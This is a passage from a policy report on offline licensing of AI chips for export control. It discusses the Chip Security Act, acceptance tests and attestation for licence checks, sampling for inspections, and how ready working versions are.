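Supporters of licensing think it could increase sales. An ordinary export is permanent, so officials have to consider everyone who might hold the chip over its whole life. With a licence that lasts 6.8 days, they can approve a buyer now and change their minds later. A government could replace a ban on a whole country with approval for particular data centres, or allow some sales that it now forbids. Petrie thinks the prospect of more sales might persuade Nvidia and its competitors to adopt licensing.

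The argument is stronger for countries where smugglers operate than for countries whose governments want the chips unlocked. Where smuggling is the concern, the buyer wants to keep its approval and usually admits inspectors. A government that wants the chips unlocked could have a state laboratory work on them openly, and if the laboratory found a cheap way around the check, a limited sale would become permanent. The US government is not offering China such a deal now. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that the defence bill before Congress would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

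A maker would also want some assurance of new sales before it redesigned its chips. If the government promised to lift specific restrictions once a chip passed certain tests, the maker could compare the extra revenue with the cost of the redesign.

### What US law asks for

No US law requires offline licensing. The nearest proposal in Congress, the Chip Security Act, is about detecting diversion, not disabling chips.

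The original Senate version of the U.S. *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. It would also have required the Commerce Department to study further measures, including ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. That study could have covered offline licensing. The bill expressed hope that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible export controls.

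The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026 by a vote of 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June, Representative Huizenga of Michigan offered a further revision as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism need not be part of the chip and could instead be regular on-site audits, statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, or location checks over the internet.

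The June text states that it does not direct the Commerce Secretary to require anything that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing confines a chip to an approved area). A check that stops the chip when its licence runs out would presumably count. But this wording does not forbid the Secretary from requiring such a mechanism. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a stronger draft that would have prohibited features able to disable a chip without due process. The June text also lets the Secretary require enhanced mechanisms after studying ways to prevent unauthorised use. Lawyers could disagree about whether that would cover licensing.

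The bill has become less demanding in other ways. The June text drops the study of ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work. As Rehman notes, the main deadline had already moved from 180 days to one year in the March version, and improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the law passed. The March version required the final rule to make companies report chips that failed the check, while the June text lists this as something the rule "may include". The Secretary could also waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and met certain other conditions.

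The Secretary could choose to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would provide most of the register that an issuer would need in a future licensing scheme.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A House Republican released the text of the defence bill five days later. Shepardson and Freifeld report that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it that week. Both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it.

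The industry's main objection is feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had been more confident in private. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview.

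Foster's account is plausible, because Nvidia has said something similar in public. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". The fund adds that prototypes already run on H100s. Two people familiar with Google's operations told Reuters in 2025 that the company already tracks its own AI chips. But Google, unlike a smuggler, has no reason to defeat that tracking. None of this shows that a chipmaker could build a secure licence check.

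Foster wants to go further. His 2025 plans included possibly preventing chips from starting in restricted countries, according to PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs*. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. This is much closer to offline licensing than the Chip Security Act is. But if the check relied on a remote server, it would be online licensing, and air-gapped sites would need an alternative.

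### Chips outside the scheme

Licensing new chips would leave out those already sold. A firmware update could cover some of them, but the smugglers' customers would refuse to install it, so the chips already smuggled into China would keep working.

Honest owners would also need a reason to install firmware that can stop their chips. One inducement Petrie suggests, easier approval of future purchases, would work well on a cloud company that buys new chips every year. For example, the US government might ask a company to enrol its 50,000 older chips before buying 20,000 new ones under a fast procedure. A company with no plans to buy more would gain little. A chipmaker could also reserve new software features for enrolled chips, but that might push owners towards unofficial software. Before granting any reward, the issuer should ask for a signed report that the chip can no longer run its old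 firmware.

The June text of the Chip Security Act leaves another gap because it would not apply to chips in the United States. If makers left the licence check out of chips for American customers, a smuggler could buy those chips and ship them abroad. A licensing law would work better if it required makers to build the check into every advanced chip, even if domestic owners received their licences automatically. American companies would then bear some of the cost of a policy aimed at foreign smugglers.

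The United States can impose the same rule on Nvidia, AMD and other American designers, so that none gains by leaving out the licence check, but it cannot make Huawei build the check into chips designed and sold in China. Under the June text, the Secretary could waive the requirements partly because of the volume of foreign chips they did not cover.

How much these gaps matter depends on the scheme's purpose. Licensing can still help export controls by making newly smuggled American chips less useful, even while older and foreign chips remain available. For an international limit on AI training, Aarne and Petrie warn that a country could stockpile chips without the controls and train a forbidden model on them, so the agreement would also need a register of those chips.

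## Testing whether a licence check can be trusted

A regulator that relies on licensed chips needs evidence that the licence check works, preferably from someone other than the chipmaker. Petrie wants auditors and researchers with no ties to chipmakers to review the design and try to break it, because chipmakers' desire to keep costs low and avoid disrupting customers can conflict with security. Aarne and Petrie add that chipmakers compromise on security testing in the rush to release new products, and that buyers are usually poorly equipped to notice.

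### An acceptance test

A regulator could pick 20 finished chips at random and give them to an independent laboratory. The laboratory could test seven claims in order, since each result depends on the earlier ones. For example, a chip's ability to reject forged licences is no use if its owner can replace the key.

| Claim | Evidence | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The root keys are burned and locked | Hashes read from the chip match the published values, and writes to used slots, spare slots and selection bits all fail | A wrong value, or a blank slot that accepts a new key |
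| 2. Debug access is closed | The port reaches no processor in any mode, and the maker accounts for every key or token that can reopen it | The port works after a change of settings, or one token opens many chips |
| 3. The chip refuses unsigned and outdated firmware | It rejects an altered release, a release signed with the wrong key and a genuine old release, on every start-up route | Any of the three runs, even briefly |
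| 4. The chip refuses altered, copied and reused licences | It rejects a licence with a changed allowance, one for another chip and one it has already used, even after a power cut | The allowance goes up |
| 5. The meters are consistent | The counts match one another and an outside clock, on idle and busy chips and at several clock speeds | A count stops, resets or drifts beyond the agreed tolerance |
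| 6. The halt is effective | The chip stops useful work within the agreed time when its allowance runs out in the middle of a job | Some program keeps producing correct results |
| 7. The signing keys are under control | Every licence the auditors find on a chip appears in the issuer's log, and nobody can sign alone | A signature or a copy of a key that nobody can explain |

The laboratory should pair every test that expects a refusal with one that uses a valid input. A dead chip would pass steps 3 and 4 because it refuses everything, so the laboratory should also check that the chip starts with current firmware and accepts a genuine licence. Some of the tests can permanently change a chip, for instance by raising its minimum firmware version, so the laboratory should not return tested chips to service.

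Petrie's 2024 paper ranks firmware verification, rollback protection and protected memory for used licences as highly important, though a chip that requests a fresh licence at each start can do without the protected memory. It ranks attestation, redundant meters and tamper protection as of medium importance. A regulator could reject any chip that lacks a highly important feature, and only restrict where a maker may sell chips that lack one of medium importance.

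Twenty chips are far too few to show how often a chip stops by mistake. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 per chip per day, a tester needs about 300,000 chip-days with no wrongful stops. That would take 41 years with twenty chips, or a month with 10,000. The stricter target of 1 in 6 million would limit a run on 16,384 chips to about one interruption a year, and testing it would take six months with 100,000 chips. Only a large pilot in working data centres could supply this evidence.

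The seven steps also assume that the circuits are intact. O'Gara and colleagues call for rigorous tests of existing counters, meters and protected memory, and Ansari quotes the RAND team's finding that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". The laboratory should therefore physically attack some of the samples after the seven steps. The regulator needs to know the cost of the first successful attack, the cost of repeating it on another chip and the share of chips that survive, rather than just a pass or fail, because these figures determine what a smuggler would pay for each usable chip.

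### Attestation step by step

A laboratory can test only samples, but attestation lets a regulator query every chip in use if the owner cooperates. For chip 4127, attestation would work as follows.

1. **Challenge.** The regulator sends the chip a nonce, so that the owner cannot send back an old report.
2. **Measurement.** The chip gathers the hashes of the firmware it started with, its minimum firmware version and the highest licence ID it has used.
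3. **Signature.** The chip signs these values and the nonce with a private key that only it holds.
4. **Verification.** The regulator checks the signature with the public key that the maker recorded for chip 4127. It confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the hashes with the maker's list for approved firmware.

At an air-gapped site, staff would carry the challenge in and the report out.

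Nvidia already runs a similar check on some of its GPUs as part of Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service. According to Nvidia, software on the host computer requests measurements from the GPU, whose certificates lead back to a root of trust that Nvidia controls. Nvidia's servers compare the measurements with reference values created when the company builds the firmware, and return a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on request.

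For licensing, the report would have to include more than a firmware hash. The hash shows which release started, but not whether the chip would also accept an older one. Petrie notes that makers might have to add a new field for the minimum firmware version the chip accepts. They would also have to add the licence count.

With those fields, attestation can prove which firmware the chip started, that the chip will reject older releases, and how many licences it has used. It cannot prove that the firmware is free of bugs or that the meter counts correctly. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the same limit in another field, where attestation confirms that an approved AI model ran but not that the model performs well. The attestation report describes the code as it was at start-up, so it may look normal even if an owner has since used a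 bug to take control of the firmware.

The licence check depends on the device's private key staying secret. An owner who extracted the key from chip 4127 could load it onto an ordinary computer and use that to answer every challenge with a report that passes, while the chip ran old firmware. The nonce would not prevent this, because the computer could sign each new one. If every chip has its own key, each extraction compromises the reports of only one chip. It would be much worse if someone stole the maker's key for certifying devices, because the thief could certify chips that do not exist. The grant-evaluation paper warns that states with detailed knowledge of a processor's design might be able to forge reports that ordinary attackers could not.

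A stolen device key would not let the owner sign licences, so the licence check itself would still work. But the issuer could no longer tell whether the owner was stockpiling licences or had kept firmware with a known flaw.

Chips that nobody has tampered with can also fail attestation. Nvidia can repair some Hopper GPUs by blowing fuses that permanently switch off a faulty memory channel. The repaired GPU works normally, but its measurements have changed, and Nvidia warns that older drivers report a mismatch. An issuer that automatically withheld licences after a failed report would punish owners for a legitimate repair. It should first ask for a new report with a current driver, and send an inspector only if the new report also fails.

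A regulator that does not want to depend on Nvidia's servers to verify GPUs could use Intel's service, which can also check H100s and B200s, singly or in groups. A second verifier guards against a mistake or an outage at Nvidia, but both services rely on the keys inside the chips. Outsiders will also find it hard to judge how far to trust the chips' reports, because most of Nvidia's firmware is closed.

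### Reviews, proofs, prizes and certificates

Attestation can confirm that a chip runs the approved design. Showing that the design deserved approval requires other kinds of evidence, only some of which were developed with a hostile owner in mind.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main gap | Hostile owner considered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open design | Outsiders can search for flaws | The chip on sale may differ from the published design | Varies by project |
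| Independent code review | The check has no mistake that the reviewers could find | Subtle flaws | Only if the reviewers are told to |
| Formal verification | The code obeys a stated rule for every possible input | Rules nobody stated, and damaged circuits | Only if the rules cover the owner's attacks |
| Imaging of sample chips | The factory built the approved layout | Chips outside the sample, and flaws in the layout itself | No, the main concern is a dishonest factory |
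| Bug bounty | Skilled outsiders can or cannot find an attack | A lack of reports is weak evidence | Yes, if researchers get chips to attack |
| FIPS 140-3 certificate | A cryptographic module meets a fixed list of requirements | The meter and the halt | At the upper levels, which cover attackers who hold the device |
| Common Criteria certificate | A product meets its own written security target | Anything the target leaves out | Yes for smart cards, otherwise it depends on the target |

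Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design follows a rule. For a licence check, one rule might be that the highest used licence ID never decreases, and another that the computing units are on only while some allowance remains. A laboratory might test a few thousand licences, but a proof covers every possible licence. O'Gara and colleagues think that proving every component correct in all circumstances is probably infeasible, and suggest concentrating on the most critical ones.

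A proof also assumes that the circuits compute correctly, and an attacker can break that assumption by inducing a fault. O'Gara and colleagues cite Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws, as examples of attacks that exploit gaps between layers of a design. The layers can each look correct and still be insecure in combination, so someone has to examine the whole system as well as its parts.

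Aarne and Petrie conclude that reviewers can check firmware and the logic of a small processor after someone else has designed them, so existing open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra may be a good starting point. Physical defences are much harder to verify this way, they argue, so rival countries may have to design the enclosure together.

CNAS proposed bug bounties and official teams of attackers, starting with a public prize for flaws in the security hardware of today's AI chips. The prize would be cheap and could begin before a licensing scheme is finished. Aarne and Petrie would also give security researchers randomly chosen chips, so that the maker could not hand out specially prepared ones. But a prize appeals mainly to honest researchers. A smuggler could probably outbid any bounty for a flaw that cheaply unlocked 10,000 smuggled chips, since at $30,000 a chip it would make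 $300 million worth of hardware usable.

A security certificate may not cover everything a licence check depends on. FIPS 140-3 covers only the part of a product that performs cryptography, so a chip could have a certified signature checker but a meter that anyone can reset. Under Common Criteria, the maker states which threats the product must resist in a document called the security target. If the maker assumes a trustworthy owner, the certificate is of little use for export control, so the regulator has to read the target. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a new standard for AI hardware, modelled on the top two levels of FIPS 140, with extra requirements for leakage and high-performance chips. Even certification to that standard would not guarantee safe software, and a software flaw exposed the key in the older IBM device.

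### How many chips to inspect

Once chips are in use, inspectors can check a random sample for signs of tampering. Suppose an owner has altered 1% of the chips at a large site. Each chip the inspectors pick has a 99% chance of being unaltered, so the chance that they miss every altered chip after n picks is 0.99 to the power of n. This first falls below 5% at 299 picks, so inspectors need to check 299 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

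| Share of chips altered | Chips to inspect for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of the site has little effect on the sample size needed. With 10,000 chips, of which 100 are altered, inspectors need to test 294. The sample has to be random.

The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise only half, a sample of 300 gives a 78% chance of finding one, and they need about 600 chips to get back to 95%. If the tampering leaves no trace they can see, inspecting every chip on the site would not help. This is why tamper-evident seals matter, and the laboratory should test the seals by giving inspectors a mix of altered and unaltered chips without saying which are which.

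More thorough methods quickly become expensive. Taking apart and imaging 300 chips would destroy $9 million worth of hardware. Inspectors could instead examine the seals on all 300 and image only ten, but the chance that those ten included an altered chip would be only about 10%.

Sampling can also be used at the factory, where Aarne and Petrie propose extensive tests on about one in every 1,000 finished devices. Testers would feed them unexpected inputs, trigger the mechanism that disables a device after tampering, and image some of them in detail. If an attacker slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance of testing at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. (The paper's footnote mislabels this as the chance of testing none.) Testing three in every 1,000 would raise the chance to 95%. Aarne and Petrie would also distribute the finished devices to customers at random, so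 that the attacker could not buy the altered batch.

A backdoor in the shared layout would be in every chip, so the examiner would need only one sample. But they would have to recognise a few suspicious transistors among billions.

### How close a working version is

The published estimates of readiness look more independent than they are.

| Estimate | What would be ready | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
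| Petrie, 2024 | Firmware proof of concept | 3 months |
| Petrie, 2024 | More robust firmware version | 6 months |
| Petrie, 2024 | Hardware version in new chips | 2 to 4 years |
| CNAS, 2024 | Hardened security module | 18 months to 4 years |
| Ansari, 2026 | Hardware-enforced licensing | No date; still requires research and development |

Petrie cites the CNAS report for the hardware figure, and Ansari repeats the CNAS range when discussing on-chip meters. The three papers therefore rely largely on one judgement about hardware, made in January 2024. Petrie calls the firmware figures rough because they depend on chip details that makers have not published.

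CNAS counted from when leading companies start serious work, so if they started now, a hardened module would be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. Ansari, again citing CNAS, adds four years for such chips to become widespread enough, which would happen between 2032 and 2034.

Ansari's "Requires R&D" rating means that a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. This is consistent with Petrie's estimate of six months, because Petrie was describing firmware that would stop ordinary attackers, while Ansari was rating hardware meant to withstand determined ones. Ansari puts remote attestation and licensing built on existing commercial security features in a more advanced category, for mechanisms that engineers could develop without fundamental research.

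Baker and colleagues explain why progress on hardware may be slow. When the same chip does the AI work and enforces the rules, tighter security can delay or change the whole product, which conflicts with the maker's commercial interests. They suggest moving verification to separate devices, which specialists could design without changing the AI chip. That could suit a treaty with inspections, but it would do little against smuggling, because smugglers could take the chips and leave these devices behind.

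Several parts of offline licensing already work in commercial products. With Intel On Demand, a processor could check a signed licence without contacting Intel. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026), and NVIDIA says it covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by the end of November. Fewer GPUs than that are attested, because the service attests only Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, not Hopper chips such as the H100. Its software only reads data and cannot stop a chip.

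Protection across many chips has also improved. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized system announced in January 2026, encrypts the links between its 72 GPUs and 36 central processors, VentureBeat reports. Nvidia added this encryption to protect customers' data, but it would also remove one obstacle to sealed enclosures.

Work has also begun to appear on reprogrammable chips, which O'Gara and colleagues suggested as a place to start. *WADJET* (2026), published in November, sets out an architecture and protocol for authorising whole jobs on reprogrammable accelerators, and reports experiments. Authorising a job is close to checking a licence, but a licence also needs a meter and a halt mechanism that work over days or weeks. A prototype on a reprogrammable chip can test the logic of a design, but not how the design would cope with the heat, speed and packaging of an AI chip.

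Nobody has published a test of all the parts together, in which an AI chip checks a licence, meters its use and halts while skilled attackers with physical access try to keep it running. Ansari's review cites an earlier assessment that found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. A chipmaker may have built one privately, but a regulator cannot rely on an unpublished test.

### How much assurance each use needs

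The seven-step test and regular attestation should be enough for cloud companies in countries with effective courts. These companies have contracts and reputations to lose, and firmware-based licensing would mainly catch carelessness and theft. Petrie's proof of concept could be tried at these companies first, along with the large pilot needed to measure wrongful stops.

For exports to places where smugglers operate but inspectors can visit, the regulator should also require an independent review of the code, tamper-evident seals and surprise inspections of about 300 chips at large sites. Nvidia plans to keep checking customers' sites in person after shipment, even as it makes Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some overseas cloud companies.

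A treaty between rivals would need tests that each side can repeat in its own laboratories, on samples it picked itself. Ansari describes a framework for auditing AI whose highest level of assurance combines short-notice inspections with destructive tests of sample hardware. The framework's designers say this level is not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

The most demanding use of a licence check is to allow sales of chips that a government would otherwise ban, to buyers who may attack them openly. The check would have to be in hardware, and published results from physical attacks would have to show that unlocking each chip costs too much to be worthwhile. No AI chip has publicly met that standard. Until one does, it is safer to use licences as CNAS suggested for early firmware versions, as an added precaution on exports that the government already plans to allow.
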